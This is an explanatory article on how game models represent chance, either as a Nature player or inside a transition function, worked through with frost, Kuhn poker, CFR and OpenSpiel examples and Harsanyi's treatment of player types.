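# Nature as a Player: How Game Models Represent Chance and the Environment

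## Chance moves, Nature and stochastic games

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several parties make decisions and each party's result depends on what the others decide. Many of these situations also depend on events that nobody decides, such as the order of a shuffled deck, the weather or the failure of a machine. Game theorists often assign these events to an extra player, called Nature or Chance. Researchers in multi-agent learning, who study computer programs that learn to act in a shared environment, more often include them in a rule for how the environment changes. The two formulations can have identical probabilities and payoffs, but they differ in what they record separately, which matters when someone asks who or what produced a particular result.

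A game model states who the players are, which moves each of them has, what each knows when its turn comes and how much each values every outcome. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Representation of Games*, a chapter of course notes, treats these four items as a complete description of a game. The values are numbers called payoffs, and each player tries to maximize its expected payoff, which is the average of the payoffs weighted by their probabilities. A policy is a player's plan for every situation in which it might have to move, including situations that the plan itself would prevent. Game theorists usually call this a "strategy". MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) uses the two words interchangeably, and its policies give a probability to each available move.

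### Nature and the strategic player

Nature moves at some positions in the game, its moves follow a fixed and known probability distribution, and it has no payoff. Farina (2024), in *Foundations of extensive-form games*, defines Nature as a fictitious player with these three properties.

A strategic player has only the ability to move in common with this. Nobody fixes its probabilities beforehand, because it picks its own policy and the other players have to work out what that policy might be. It also has a payoff, which is why it prefers one policy to another. Nature has no such preference, so the modeller must supply its probabilities from outside. Slantchev (2009), in *Game Theory*, defines a player as a decision-maker who aims at the outcomes he prefers. Nature fails that definition, and Slantchev accordingly calls it a pseudo-player whose actions are "purely mechanical and probabilistic".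 (Robust Markov games are an exception: there Nature has a goal of its own and works against the players.)

MIT OpenCourseWare assumes that the structure of a game is common knowledge, meaning that every player knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. Nature's probabilities are part of that structure, so a player who doesn't know which card was drawn from the deck still knows the odds of drawing each one.

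Nature has a fixed probability distribution at each of its positions, but players can steer towards the positions with better odds. A grower who chooses between a hillside and a valley floor, for example, may face a frost risk of 0.2 on the hillside and 0.5 in the valley. Once the crop is in the valley, the grower cannot change the 0.5 risk.

Nature can represent either a real random event or a player's ignorance of something already settled, such as an opponent's private type. In *Games with Missing Information*, Strass (2026) uses moves by nature for the first purpose, to formalise the dealing of cards. An exercise in the MIT OpenCourseWare notes illustrates the second. Player 1 believes, with probability 1/3, that Player 2 can tell two of Player 1's moves apart. A chance move with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3 represents that doubt, although the story contains no random event.

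### A farmer and a frost

Suppose a farmer chooses to plant early or late, and afterwards a frost comes with probability 0.3. An early crop does very well in a mild spring and badly in a frost. A late crop earns a middling amount either way.

```
Farmer
├── plants early ── Nature
│                   ├── frost (0.3) ......  20
│                   └── no frost (0.7) ... 100
└── plants late ─── Nature
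                    ├── frost (0.3) ......  60
                    └── no frost (0.7) ...  70
```

The expected payoff is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 100 = 76 for planting early and 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 70 = 67 for planting late, so the farmer should plant early. Planting early remains the better choice until the probability of frost reaches 3/7, or about 0.43, where the two plans have equal expected payoffs.

Now suppose the spring weather is already settled on planting day, but the farmer cannot see it. Nature's node moves to the top of the tree, and the farmer has two nodes below it, one for a frosty year and one for a mild year. These two nodes form an information set, a group of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart. A policy must prescribe the same action at every node in an information set, so the farmer still has only two plans, and they are still worth 76 and 67.

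With a perfect forecast, the farmer's information set splits in two. The farmer can then plant early in mild years and late in frosty ones, for an expected payoff of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = 88. Nature's probabilities and the payoffs at the ends of the tree are unchanged, so the extra 12 comes entirely from the farmer's knowledge of Nature's move.

With two players, one may see Nature's move while the other does not. Slantchev illustrates this with a card game borrowed from the economist Roger Myerson. Each player puts a dollar in the pot. Player 1 then draws a card that is red or black with equal probability, looks at it, and either raises by a dollar or folds. After a raise, Player 2 either matches the extra dollar or passes. Because Player 1 has seen the card, Player 1 has two information sets with one node each. Player 2 has a single information set that contains both "black, then raise"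 and "red, then raise".

A player must have the same moves available at every node of an information set. Slantchev explains why with a hypothetical extra option for Player 2, a "punt", that exists only when the card is black. Player 2 could not use it without knowing the card's colour, so the modeller would have to offer "try to punt" at both nodes and make the attempt fail when the card is red.

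### The extensive form

An extensive-form game is the formal version of such a tree. It has these parts:

- strategic players 1 to *n*, and Nature, which Farina writes as *c*;
- a finite tree with a single starting node;
- for every node that is not an end of the tree, the player who moves there and the moves available, with some nodes belonging to Nature;
- for every Nature node, a probability on each branch, adding up to 1;
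- for every strategic player, a division of its nodes into information sets;
- for every end of the tree, a payoff to each strategic player and none to Nature.

Once the players have chosen their policies, the probability that play finishes at a particular end *z* is a product:

$$P(z) = p_c(z)\,\pi_1(z)\cdots\pi_n(z)$$

Here $p_c(z)$ is the product of Nature's branch probabilities on the path to *z*, and $\pi_i(z)$ is the product of the probabilities that player *i*'s policy gives to that player's own moves on the path. The expected payoff of player *i* is the sum of $P(z)\,u_i(z)$ over all the ends, where $u_i(z)$ is the payoff to *i* at *z*. Nature's factor has the same form as the players' factors, but players adjust the $\pi_i$ in search of a higher payoff, while the modeller fixes $p_c$ in advance.

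The formula also separates two kinds of randomness that are easy to confuse. If the farmer tosses a coin to decide between early and late planting, the expected payoff is 71.5, halfway between 76 and 67. The coin toss is part of the farmer's policy, which the farmer can change, while the frost is a chance move by Nature.

Chance moves have been part of modern game theory from the start. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern separated personal moves, which a player decides, from chance moves, which a device such as a shuffle decides with definite probabilities. Kuhn's *Extensive games and the problem of information* (1953) gave the game tree its general form. The definition derived from Kuhn's work sorts the nodes into *n* + 1 groups, one for each of the *n* strategic players and one for chance. Textbooks now call the owner of the last group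 Nature or Chance.

A modeller can also make Nature vanish by averaging. In an example from the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, a fair coin decides who moves. On heads, Player 1 chooses between left, which pays 5 to Player 1 and nothing to Player 2, and right, which pays 2 to each. On tails, Player 2 chooses between left, which pays 3 to each, and right, which pays 0 to Player 1 and −5 to Player 2. The averages over the coin fill a small table, with Player 1's payoff written before Player 2's:

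| | Player 2 plans left | Player 2 plans right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plans left** | 4, 1.5 | 2.5, −2.5 |
| **Player 1 plans right** | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, −1.5 |

Game theorists call this table the normal form. It is enough for choosing a policy, because left is better for each player whatever the other plans. But no single play gives a payoff of 4 or 1.5, and only one of the two players moves in each play. Someone who had only the table would think that both players act every time. They also could not tell from the table that the game includes a coin toss, because many different trees share the same normal form.

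### Chance inside the transition function

A tree suits a game that ends after a few moves. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced a different model for play that may go on indefinitely and return to the same situations. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Raghavan sets it out as a collection of payoff tables, and the table in play is the state. In state *s* the players choose a row *i* and a column *j*, Player II pays Player I the amount written there, and the game moves to table *k* with probability *q*(*k* | *s*, *i*, *j*). Both players know all the tables and these probabilities. The function *q* replaces the dealer or chance node, and its probabilities depend on the present state and the choices both players have just made.

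Shapley's games also have to stop. Each pair of choices carries some probability that play ends there, and the lecture notes *Shapley's Stochastic Games* use this to show that the totals stay finite. Let *s* now stand for the smallest of these stopping probabilities and *M* for the largest payment in either direction. The chance of surviving each stage is at most 1 − *s*, so the expected total cannot exceed

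$$M + (1-s)M + (1-s)^2M + \dots = \frac{M}{s}$$

If each step has a payment of at most 10 and at least a 0.1 probability of ending the game, no player can expect to win or lose more than 100 in total. The end of the game is a chance event, determined by the same rule as every other change of state.

A modeller can still assign these events to a player. Gimbert's *Stochastic Games* introduces the subject to students as a game with three players: Maximizer, Minimizer and Nature.

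Shapley's two players have exactly opposed interests and always know which payoff table they are playing. Later work relaxed both conditions. Fink extended Shapley's existence result for equilibria to many players whose interests need not be opposed, as *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* recounts. Ferguson, Shapley and Weber studied games in which the players do not know precisely which subgame they are in and may learn about it from one another's choices and from chance. The problem came from conversations at a 1970 workshop in Berkeley.

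The partially observable stochastic game, or POSG, allows for both. It is a common model in multi-agent learning, where the players are usually called agents and the payoffs arrive step by step as rewards. For a set of agents *N*, one can write it as the tuple

$$\langle N,\; S,\; \{A_i\},\; T,\; \{R_i\},\; \{\Omega_i\},\; \{O_i\}\rangle$$

*S* is the set of states and $A_i$ is the set of actions open to agent *i*. The transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that the next state is $s'$ when the agents together take the actions $a$ in state $s$. $R_i$ is agent *i*'s reward for that step. $\Omega_i$ is the set of observations agent *i* might receive, and $O_i$ gives the probability of each. At every step, all the agents act at once, the game moves to a new state according to *T*, and each agent receives its reward and its observation but may not see the state itself.

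Most of the chance in a POSG comes from *T*. Some may come from $O_i$, if a sensor is noisy, and some from the choice of starting state. The agents' own randomising is still part of their policies, as it is in the game tree.

The farmer's tree becomes a line or two of numbers. From the state "unplanted", the action "plant early" leads to "early crop, frosted" with probability 0.3 and to "early crop, healthy" with probability 0.7, for rewards of 20 and 100. The expected reward is 76, as before, but the planting and the frost are now a single transition between states, whereas in the tree each has its own branch. To recover the separate branches, a modeller can unfold any finite POSG with a fixed number of steps into a tree. The agents' simultaneous actions become successive moves, with information sets that hide each move from the agents who follow. A Nature node comes next, with probabilities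 taken from *T*.

### Three questions about any model with chance in it

In the farmer's tree, Nature determines only whether there is a frost. It moves after the farmer plants, with the same odds on both branches. In other models, Nature may deal cards, assign players' types or end the game.

If the modeller replaces the two Nature nodes with the averages 76 and 67, the farmer still plants early. But the model no longer includes the four separate results, so there is no way to tell a good year from a bad one.

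Including Nature as a player lets a model separate the effect of chance on an outcome from the effect of a player's choice. Suppose the farmer plants early, the frost comes and the payoff is 20. Without the frost it would have been 100, and with a late planting and the same frost it would have been 60. The frost therefore lowered the payoff by 80, and planting early lowered it by 40. These figures compare the outcome with different alternatives, so they are not shares of one loss. An insurer would want the figure for the frost, and a neighbour deciding when to plant in a frosty year would want the figure for early planting.

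## Kuhn poker with and without a Nature player

The farmer had no opponent, but in a card game Nature deals to two strategic players, and each sees only part of the deal. Ordinary poker has 2,598,960 possible five-card hands, too many for anyone to analyse completely on paper. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, Kuhn reduced the deck to three cards and each hand to one card, which let him work out every optimal policy for both players.

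In Farina's version of Kuhn poker, the cards are a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each player puts in a stake of $1, called the ante, and receives one card face down. Nobody sees the third card. The betting then goes as follows:

- Player 1 either checks, which adds no money, or bets $1.
- If Player 1 checks, Player 2 may check or bet $1. After two checks the players show their cards, and the higher card wins $1 from the other player.
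- If Player 1 checks and Player 2 bets, Player 1 either folds and loses $1, or calls the bet, and the higher card wins $2.
- If Player 1 bets, Player 2 either folds and loses $1, or calls, and the higher card wins $2.

Nature moves first in the tree and picks one of six deals, each with probability 1/6. In the drawing below, "QJ" means that Player 1 has the Queen and Player 2 has the Jack. The numbers are Player 1's payoffs, and Player 2's payoffs are the negatives of these.

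```
Nature
├── JQ (1/6) ...
├── JK (1/6) ...
├── QJ (1/6) ── Player 1
│               ├── checks ── Player 2
│               │             ├── checks ............. +1
│               │             └── bets ── Player 1
│               │                         ├── folds .. −1
│               │                         └── calls .. +2
│               └── bets ──── Player 2
│                             ├── folds .............. +1
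│                             └── calls .............. +2
├── QK (1/6) ...
├── KJ (1/6) ...
└── KQ (1/6) ...
```

The other deals allow the same betting sequences, but the winner can differ when the players show their cards. Each of the six deals can end in five ways, so there are thirty possible plays.

Player 1 holds a Queen in both QJ and QK and cannot tell them apart, so the two positions belong to one information set. The 24 nodes at which a player moves pair up in this way into twelve information sets, six for each player. The pairing depends on the rules about who sees which card, not on Nature's probabilities. In one of Farina's variations, Player 2 never looks at their own card. Nature still has six branches, each with probability 1/6, but Player 2 has only two information sets of six nodes each, one after a check and one after a bet.

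### One pair of policies, worked by hand

Suppose Player 1 always checks at first. If Player 2 then bets, Player 1 folds a Jack, calls with a King, and calls with a Queen one time in three. After a check, Player 2 bets with a King, checks with a Queen, and bets with a Jack one time in three. That last bet is a bluff. (If Player 1 did bet, Player 2 would fold a Jack, call with a King and call with a Queen one time in three.)

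| Deal | What happens after Player 1 checks | Player 1's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| JQ | Player 2 checks and wins | −1 |
| JK | Player 2 bets, Player 1 folds | −1 |
| QJ | Player 2 checks (2/3) and loses, or bluffs (1/3) | 2/3 |
| QK | Player 2 bets; Player 1 folds (2/3) or calls and loses (1/3) | −4/3 |
| KJ | Player 2 checks (2/3) and loses $1, or bluffs (1/3) and loses $2 | 4/3 |
| KQ | Player 2 checks and loses | 1 |

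In the QJ row, when Player 2 bluffs, Player 1 calls one time in three and wins $2, and otherwise folds and loses $1. Player 1's average payoff after a bluff is therefore zero, so the row comes to 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 2/3. The six payoffs add up to −1/3, and since each deal has probability 1/6, Player 1's expected payoff is −1/18, a loss of about 5.6 cents a hand.

Neither player can raise this payoff by changing only their own policy. Game theorists call such a pair of policies a Nash equilibrium. Kuhn poker is also zero-sum, meaning one player wins exactly what the other loses. In a two-player zero-sum game, every Nash equilibrium gives Player 1 the same expected payoff, called the value of the game. Kuhn calculated the value as −1/18.

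Player 1 has other optimal policies. In these, Player 1 may first bet a King with any probability *γ*, but must then bet a Jack with probability *γ*/3 and call with a Queen with probability *γ*/3 + 1/3. The policy in the table is the case *γ* = 0. Player 2 has only one optimal policy. Kuhn attributed Player 1's disadvantage to having to act first, but it also depends on the stakes, since the value of the game is 0 if the bet is twice the ante.

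### Reach probabilities

Multiplying Nature's factor by the players' factors gives the probability of any position in the tree, and not only of its ends. Suppose Player 1 has a Queen, has checked and now faces a bet. There are two positions in this information set, and with the policies above their probabilities are:

| Deal | Nature | Player 1 | Player 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QJ | 1/6 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/18 |
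| QK | 1/6 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 |

The bet is therefore a bluff with probability 1/4. Calling has an expected payoff of 1/4 × 2 − 3/4 × 2 = −1, the same as folding, so Player 1 gains nothing by calling more or less often.

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), an algorithm behind several of the strongest poker programs, uses these factors separately. It finds approximate equilibria by repeatedly playing policies against each other and adjusting them after each round. At every information set, it adds up how much more each action would have earned than the policy did. This running total is the action's regret. The next policy chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets, or with equal probability if no regret is positive. In a two-player zero-sum game whose players forget nothing, the average of all these policies approaches a Nash equilibrium.

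CFR weights the payoffs at a position *h* by the probability of reaching it without player *i*'s own factor, as Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making*, set out:

$$P_{-i}(h) = p_c(h)\prod_{j \neq i}\pi_j(h)$$

Here $p_c$ is Nature's factor and $\pi_j$ is player *j*'s. The weight is the probability of reaching *h* if player *i* always chose the actions that lead there.

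Suppose Player 1's current policy is to always bet with a Queen. Player 1 then never checks a Queen, and so never faces a bet with one, which makes the full probability of both positions 0. If CFR used that probability as the weight, it would learn nothing about whether to call there. CFR leaves out Player 1's own factor, so the weights stay positive whenever Player 2 sometimes bets.

At the start of a run, both players choose each action with equal probability. Player 2 bets half the time with either card, so the two positions each have a weight of 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12. The weighted value of calling is 2/12 − 2/12 = 0, and the weighted value of folding is −1/12 − 1/12 = −1/6. Player 1's current policy, which calls half the time and folds half the time, has a value of −1/12. Calling therefore has a regret of +1/12 and folding has a regret of −1/12, so Player 1 always calls with a Queen in the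 next round.

The result is wrong if a program counts a player's factor as Nature's. Suppose Player 2 uses the optimal policy, and Player 1 bets a King half the time and checks it half the time. The weighted value of checking is 1/6 × 4/3 + 1/6 × 1 = 7/18, and the value of betting is also 7/18. If the program treats Player 1's probability of checking, 1/2, as part of the deal's probability, the value of checking falls to 7/36, while the value of betting stays at 7/18. The program would then record regret for not betting more often, although the two actions are equally good.

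Kovařík and colleagues run into this problem when they cut a large game into smaller ones. Each smaller game opens with a chance node that stands for everything before it, including the players' own moves, so every player's factor becomes a chance factor. Their remedy, which they call "somewhat unprincipled", is to announce the players' original probabilities at the start of the smaller game so that the algorithm can put them back in the right places.

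### Dealing the cards in OpenSpiel

OpenSpiel is a free library of games and learning algorithms. According to OpenSpiel's *open_spiel Documentation* (2026), most of its games handle randomness with an explicit chance player. This short program plays one hand of Kuhn poker with random bets:

```python
import random
import pyspiel

kuhn = pyspiel.load_game("kuhn_poker")
hand = kuhn.new_initial_state()

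while not hand.is_terminal():
    if hand.is_chance_node():            # Nature's turn
        cards, odds = zip(*hand.chance_outcomes())
        move = random.choices(cards, weights=odds)[0]
    else:                                # a strategic player's turn
        move = random.choice(hand.legal_actions())
    hand.apply_action(move)

print(hand.returns())                    # one payoff per strategic player
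```

The function `chance_outcomes()` returns a list of cards with their probabilities. OpenSpiel deals one card at a time, so the program runs Nature's branch twice in each hand. The first card has three possible values, each with probability 1/3, and the second has two, each with probability 1/2, so each deal again has probability 1/6.

Nature's moves and the players' moves both go through `apply_action`, but Nature has no payoff in `returns()`, and OpenSpiel leaves it out of the number of players. `full_history()` lists every move and who made it. Anyone who wants to separate the luck of the deal from the quality of the betting, as luck-correction methods for poker do, can get the deals from that list.

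Every game in OpenSpiel has a chance mode. The library's reference page for game types lists tic-tac-toe as `DETERMINISTIC` and Leduc poker, a slightly larger relative of Kuhn poker, as `EXPLICIT_STOCHASTIC`. In the explicit mode, a program can list all the outcomes of a chance node, which it must do to calculate an expected payoff or a reach probability exactly. It can also save time by drawing a single deal at random while still examining every bet. The source code includes a third mode, `SAMPLED_STOCHASTIC`, for games that draw the random result inside `apply_action`. A program can play such a game but cannot list the other possible outcomes. OpenSpiel only partly supports this implicit randomness.

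Gambit, another software library for game theory, has changed its wording for chance moves. In its tutorial on a two-card poker game, the deal used to be a move by `players.chance` and is now an "event" that belongs to no player. In both versions, the root node gives the King and the Queen probability 1/2 each.

### Averaging the deals into a matrix

Kuhn removed Nature to solve the game. Player 1 has 27 pure policies, meaning policies without any randomising, and Player 2 has 64. For each pair of policies that might matter, Kuhn added up the payoffs from the six deals and entered the total in a matrix. Dividing the total by six gives the expected payoff. After Kuhn discarded the policies that a player can do without, the matrix had eight rows and four columns.

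Several cells of this matrix are 0. In the cautious pair below, both players put in extra money only with a King. In the bolder pair, Player 1 bets with a King and calls with a Queen. Player 2 bets with a King or a Jack after a check, but calls only with a King.

| | JQ | JK | QJ | QK | KJ | KQ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cautious pair** | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| **Bolder pair** | −1 | −1 | +2 | −2 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

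The matrix has the correct expected payoff for every pair of policies, so its equilibria and value are also correct. But the two pairs have the same expected payoff in the matrix, even though only the bolder one can produce a $2 loss.

The matrix also made the solution look more complicated than it is. Kuhn found twelve basic optimal policies for Player 1 and two for Player 2, and all other optimal policies are mixtures of these. Different mixtures of complete plans can prescribe the same probabilities at every information set, so in the game tree Player 1's optimal policies reduce to the family with the single parameter *γ*, and Player 2's two reduce to one.

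### Drawing all the randomness first

In Kuhn poker the only chance move is at the root. In longer poker games, more cards are dealt between rounds of betting. A modeller can move these deals to the root too, by shuffling the whole deck at the start and revealing each card at the proper time. Programmers do much the same with a random seed, a number that Nature draws at the start of a simulation and that determines every later "random" result.

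As long as nobody learns anything from the seed ahead of time, the players have the same policies as before, and each pair of policies leads to the same results with the same probabilities. The Nash equilibria are therefore unchanged, but subgames can disappear. A subgame is a part of the tree that starts at a single node, which the player to move can identify exactly, and contains everything that follows without splitting an information set.

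Suppose Player 1 is thinking of opening a shop opposite Player 2's. If Player 1 opens, Player 2 can share the market or start a price war, and the cost of a price war depends on whether the season turns out strong or weak. Player 1's payoff comes first:

```
Player 1
├── stays out .............................. 0, 4
└── opens ── Player 2
             ├── shares the market ......... 2, 2
             └── price war ── Nature
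                              ├── strong (1/2) ..  0, 1
                              └── weak (1/2) .... −2, −1
```

A price war is worth −1 to Player 1 and 0 to Player 2 on average. There are two Nash equilibria in pure policies. In one, Player 1 opens and Player 2 shares. In the other, Player 2 plans a price war, so Player 1 stays out. This is an equilibrium because Player 2 never has to carry out the threat.

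Game theorists rule out the threat by requiring that the policies also form an equilibrium in every subgame, a condition called subgame perfection. One subgame begins at Player 2's node, where Player 2 gets 2 from sharing and 0 from a price war, so carrying out the threat would violate this condition.

Now let Nature draw the season at the root, unseen by both players:

```
Nature
├── strong (1/2) ── Player 1
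│                   ├── stays out ............... 0, 4
│                   └── opens ── Player 2
│                                ├── shares ..... 2, 2
│                                └── price war .. 0, 1
└── weak (1/2) ──── Player 1
                    ├── stays out ............... 0, 4
                    └── opens ── Player 2
                                 ├── shares ..... 2, 2
                                 └── price war .. −2, −1
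```

Player 2's two nodes form one information set, and Player 1's two nodes form another. No subgame can begin at any of these nodes, so the whole game is the only subgame. Both Nash equilibria are now subgame perfect, including the one with the empty threat.

However, the players' situation has not changed. Player 2 still earns 2 by sharing and at most 1 from a price war, whatever the season. A stricter condition, which requires a best move at every information set given some belief about the season, rules out the threat in both trees. An analyst who moves randomness to the root should therefore use such a condition.

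A seed also links chance outcomes that separate Nature nodes leave unconnected. In the farmer's first tree, nothing connects the frost after early planting with the frost after late planting. If Nature draws the weather at the root, the same frost comes whether the farmer plants early or late. The question of what a late crop would have earned in this particular year has a definite answer only with such a link. Nature could also draw two independent frosts at the root, one for each planting date. The probabilities would be the same as before, but the answer could be different.

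### Moving the deal into the transition function

A modeller can also describe Kuhn poker with states and transitions. At the start nobody acts, and the transition function leads to each of six states with probability 1/6. A state contains both cards and the betting so far, and each player observes their own card and all the bets. After the deal, each action leads to exactly one next state. The order of events and the individual results are the same as in the tree.

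CFR still works on this version because it requires a separate factor for chance, but not a chance player. Kovařík and colleagues define Nature's factor as the product of the transition probabilities along the path, which keeps it separate from the players' factors, as before. They prove that CFR produces the same policies as on the tree, provided that each player's information is enough to work out the rewards so far.

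After merging, the model may no longer record which chance event occurred. Kuhn poker doesn't have this problem, because the cards remain part of the state. Suppose, though, that frost ruins a farmer's crop with probability 0.2 and hail ruins it with probability 0.1. If both lead to a state called "crop ruined", the transition function contains only their sum, 0.3. An insurer who covers hail but not frost could not settle a claim from the sequence of states unless the state also included the cause.

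### Factored-observation stochastic games

Kovařík and colleagues divide each agent's observation in a POSG into a private part and a public part, and call the resulting model a factored-observation stochastic game (FOSG). Every player receives the public part and knows that the others do too. In Kuhn poker, the cards are private observations, while checks and bets are public. A FOSG also specifies which players act in each state, so they can take turns.

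The basic FOSG puts chance events in the transition function. Kovařík and colleagues note that a modeller can add a chance player, which receives observations and takes actions like the other players but follows a fixed policy known to all. This loses no generality, because the modeller can always merge the chance player's actions back into the transition function.

To turn a FOSG into a game tree, they "unroll" it:

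1. Unfold simultaneous actions into successive hidden moves followed by a chance node, as with any POSG.
2. Make a separate node for every path from the start. If play can reach a state by two routes, or return to it, that state appears several times in the tree.
3. Put two nodes in the same information set of a player if that player has taken the same actions and received the same observations on the way to both. Group nodes into public sets in the same way, by their public observations alone.
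4. Add up each player's rewards along a path to get the payoff at its end.

For Kuhn poker, the result has four public sets in which a player has to act: at the start of the betting, after a check, after a bet, and after a check followed by a bet. Each contains six nodes, one for every deal.

Trees made in this way always have perfect recall, which means that no player forgets an earlier action or observation. They also have a consistent clock. One can give every node a time, so that play always moves to a later time and all nodes in an information set have the same time. Kovařík and colleagues prove the converse as well: every tree with perfect recall and a consistent clock comes from some FOSG. (A similar conversion links POSGs with AEC games, in which the environment takes its own turns.)

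A tree can fail the clock condition if, for example, a coin decides which of two players moves first and neither can tell whether the other has already moved. On heads, Player 1's node comes before Player 2's, and on tails it comes after. But each player's two nodes are in one information set and must have the same time, so Player 1's time would have to be both earlier and later than Player 2's. People with a watch, or just a sense of time, could not play this game as written. Kovařík and colleagues therefore consider the restriction harmless, because no game that people play in the real world violates it.

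Some trees have consistent timing but skip time steps between one node and the next. To prove the converse, Kovařík and colleagues fill each gap with chance nodes that have only one possible outcome, so Nature moves without any randomness, only to let time pass. This at most squares the number of nodes.

### Information missing from the classical tree

The unrolled tree contains more than the classical game tree, which has information sets only for the player whose turn it is. Suppose that in Kuhn poker Player 2 leaves their card face down until Player 1 has acted. When Player 2 moves, they know exactly as much as under the ordinary rules, so the classical tree is the same for both versions, even though Player 2 knows less during Player 1's turn.

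The classical tree also doesn't mark which information is public. Two people can both know a fact without it being public between them. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a traveller whose friend would gladly meet them at the airport. The friend knows the traveller would be pleased, but unless they have talked about it, the traveller should probably take a taxi.

Programs that solve a large game in pieces begin each piece at a public event, because every player can then rule out whatever is incompatible with that event. Researchers have tried to reconstruct the public events from classical trees, with poor results. Along one sequence of play in limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker, Kovařík and colleagues intuitively expect twelve public states. The best existing reconstruction gives five, and these do not match the rounds of the game. Programmers have instead written facts about poker,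 such as when the dealer turns up a card, directly into their algorithms.

Replacing the chance player would not bring this information back. The classical tree and the unrolled tree assign chance moves to Nature in exactly the same way, and differ only in their information sets and public sets. The same gap can appear in models without a Nature player. If a modeller takes a FOSG and erases the boundary between public and private observations, the result is an ordinary POSG, in which the players still observe something at every step but nothing marks which observations are public. All four combinations exist:

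| | Public information marked | Public information not marked |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance moves belong to Nature** | unrolled tree | classical tree |
| **Chance is in the transition function** | FOSG | POSG |

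## Games with unknown opponents: Nature assigns the types

The players in Kuhn poker do not know each other's cards, but each knows how much every result is worth to the other. Competing firms often know less. A firm that does not know its rival's costs cannot tell which prices the rival would find profitable. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) complained that game theorists had almost completely neglected such situations, although they are common in economic, political and military life.

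Harsanyi distinguished imperfect information, where a player does not know some earlier move, such as the deal in poker, from incomplete information, where a player does not know part of the game itself, such as another player's payoffs. Game theorists already had good methods for imperfect information, so Harsanyi turned incomplete information into imperfect information by adding an extra move by Nature.

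### Beliefs about beliefs

Firm 1's best price depends on what Firm 1 believes about Firm 2's costs. It also depends on what Firm 1 thinks Firm 2 believes about Firm 1's costs, because that belief affects Firm 2's price. Firm 2 reasons the same way, so Firm 1 must also consider what Firm 2 thinks Firm 1 believes, and so on without end.

If a belief is a probability distribution over payoffs, then a belief about a belief is a probability distribution over probability distributions, and so on for each further level. The number of beliefs also grows with the number of players. With four firms, each firm needs three beliefs about the others' payoffs and nine about the others' beliefs. Harsanyi thought this regress was the main reason the theory had made so little progress.

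A player may also not know which moves an opponent has. Harsanyi treated this as ignorance of payoffs too, by assuming that the opponent can make any of the moves in question but would suffer a huge loss from using one it doesn't really have. For example, an army that does not know how many guns the enemy owns can assume that the enemy could fire any number, but would suffer a huge loss for each gun beyond the number it owns. Every type of opponent then has the same list of moves.

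### Nature draws the types

Harsanyi's construction has five steps:

1. The modeller gathers everything that a player privately knows into a single item, the player's type. A firm's type can include its costs, its money and its information about the other firms.
2. The modeller lists the possible types of each player and gives a probability to every combination of types. This distribution is the common prior, and all the players know it.
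3. Nature draws one combination from the common prior.
4. Each player sees only their own type and works out the probabilities of the others' types from it.
5. The players move, and their payoffs depend on the moves and the types.

If $t_i$ is player *i*'s type and $t_{-i}$ is the combination of the other players' types, the calculation in step 4 is

$$p(t_{-i}\mid t_i)=\frac{p(t_i,\,t_{-i})}{\sum_{t'_{-i}}p(t_i,\,t'_{-i})}$$

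The sum in the denominator is the total probability that Nature draws $t_i$ for player *i*. A card player does the same calculation after looking at their own hand.

### An entry game

Suppose a firm is thinking of entering a market that another firm, the incumbent, has to itself. The incumbent is weak with probability *p* and tough otherwise. After an entry, it can share the market or fight with low prices. A weak incumbent loses money in a fight, while a tough one has such low costs that it earns more by fighting than by sharing. The entrant's payoff comes first:

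```
Nature
├── weak (p) ─────── Entrant
│                    ├── stays out .............. 0, 3
│                    └── enters ── Incumbent
│                                  ├── shares ... 1, 1
│                                  └── fights .. −1, −1
└── tough (1 − p) ── Entrant
                     ├── stays out .............. 0, 3
                     └── enters ── Incumbent
                                   ├── shares ... 1, 1
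                                   └── fights .. −1, 2
```

The entrant's two nodes form one information set, but the incumbent knows its own type and so can tell its two nodes apart. A weak incumbent shares and a tough one fights. Entering therefore has an expected payoff of *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, and staying out pays 0, so the entrant should enter if *p* is greater than 1/2. At *p* = 0.7, entering is worth 0.4. (As with the shop, there is also a Nash equilibrium that depends on an empty threat to fight, and the same stricter condition rules it out.)

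Only the incumbent has private information here. Now suppose that a consultant sends the entrant a confidential report on the incumbent, which may be hopeful or gloomy. The entrant then has two types, which have the same payoffs and differ only in information. Let the common prior be:

| | Incumbent is weak | Incumbent is tough |
|---|---|---|
| **Report is hopeful** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Report is gloomy** | 0.2 | 0.3 |

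After a hopeful report, the entrant believes the incumbent is weak with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and enters. After a gloomy report, the probability is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the entrant stays out. The incumbent has not read the report, but a weak incumbent assigns probability 0.4/0.6 = 2/3 to its being hopeful, and a tough incumbent assigns probability 0.1/0.4 = 1/4.

The same four numbers determine every belief about a belief. A weak incumbent thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the entrant assigns probability 0.8 to "weak", and a 1/3 chance that the entrant assigns it 0.4. An entrant with a hopeful report assigns probability 0.8 to the incumbent having exactly those beliefs. Anyone can continue this to any depth without new information, so the regress no longer causes any trouble.

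Harsanyi argued that a type could stand for a player's whole series of beliefs about beliefs. In *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information*, Mertens and Zamir (1985) built the formal model his argument needed and proved that a game with finitely many states can approximate any game of this kind.

### The same game without Nature

A modeller can leave out Nature's draw and the common prior, and instead give each type of each player a list of moves, a payoff function and a belief about the other players' types. In the entry game without the report, the entrant assigns probability *p* to the incumbent being weak, and each type of incumbent knows what the entrant believes. In an equilibrium, every type does the best it can given its own beliefs.

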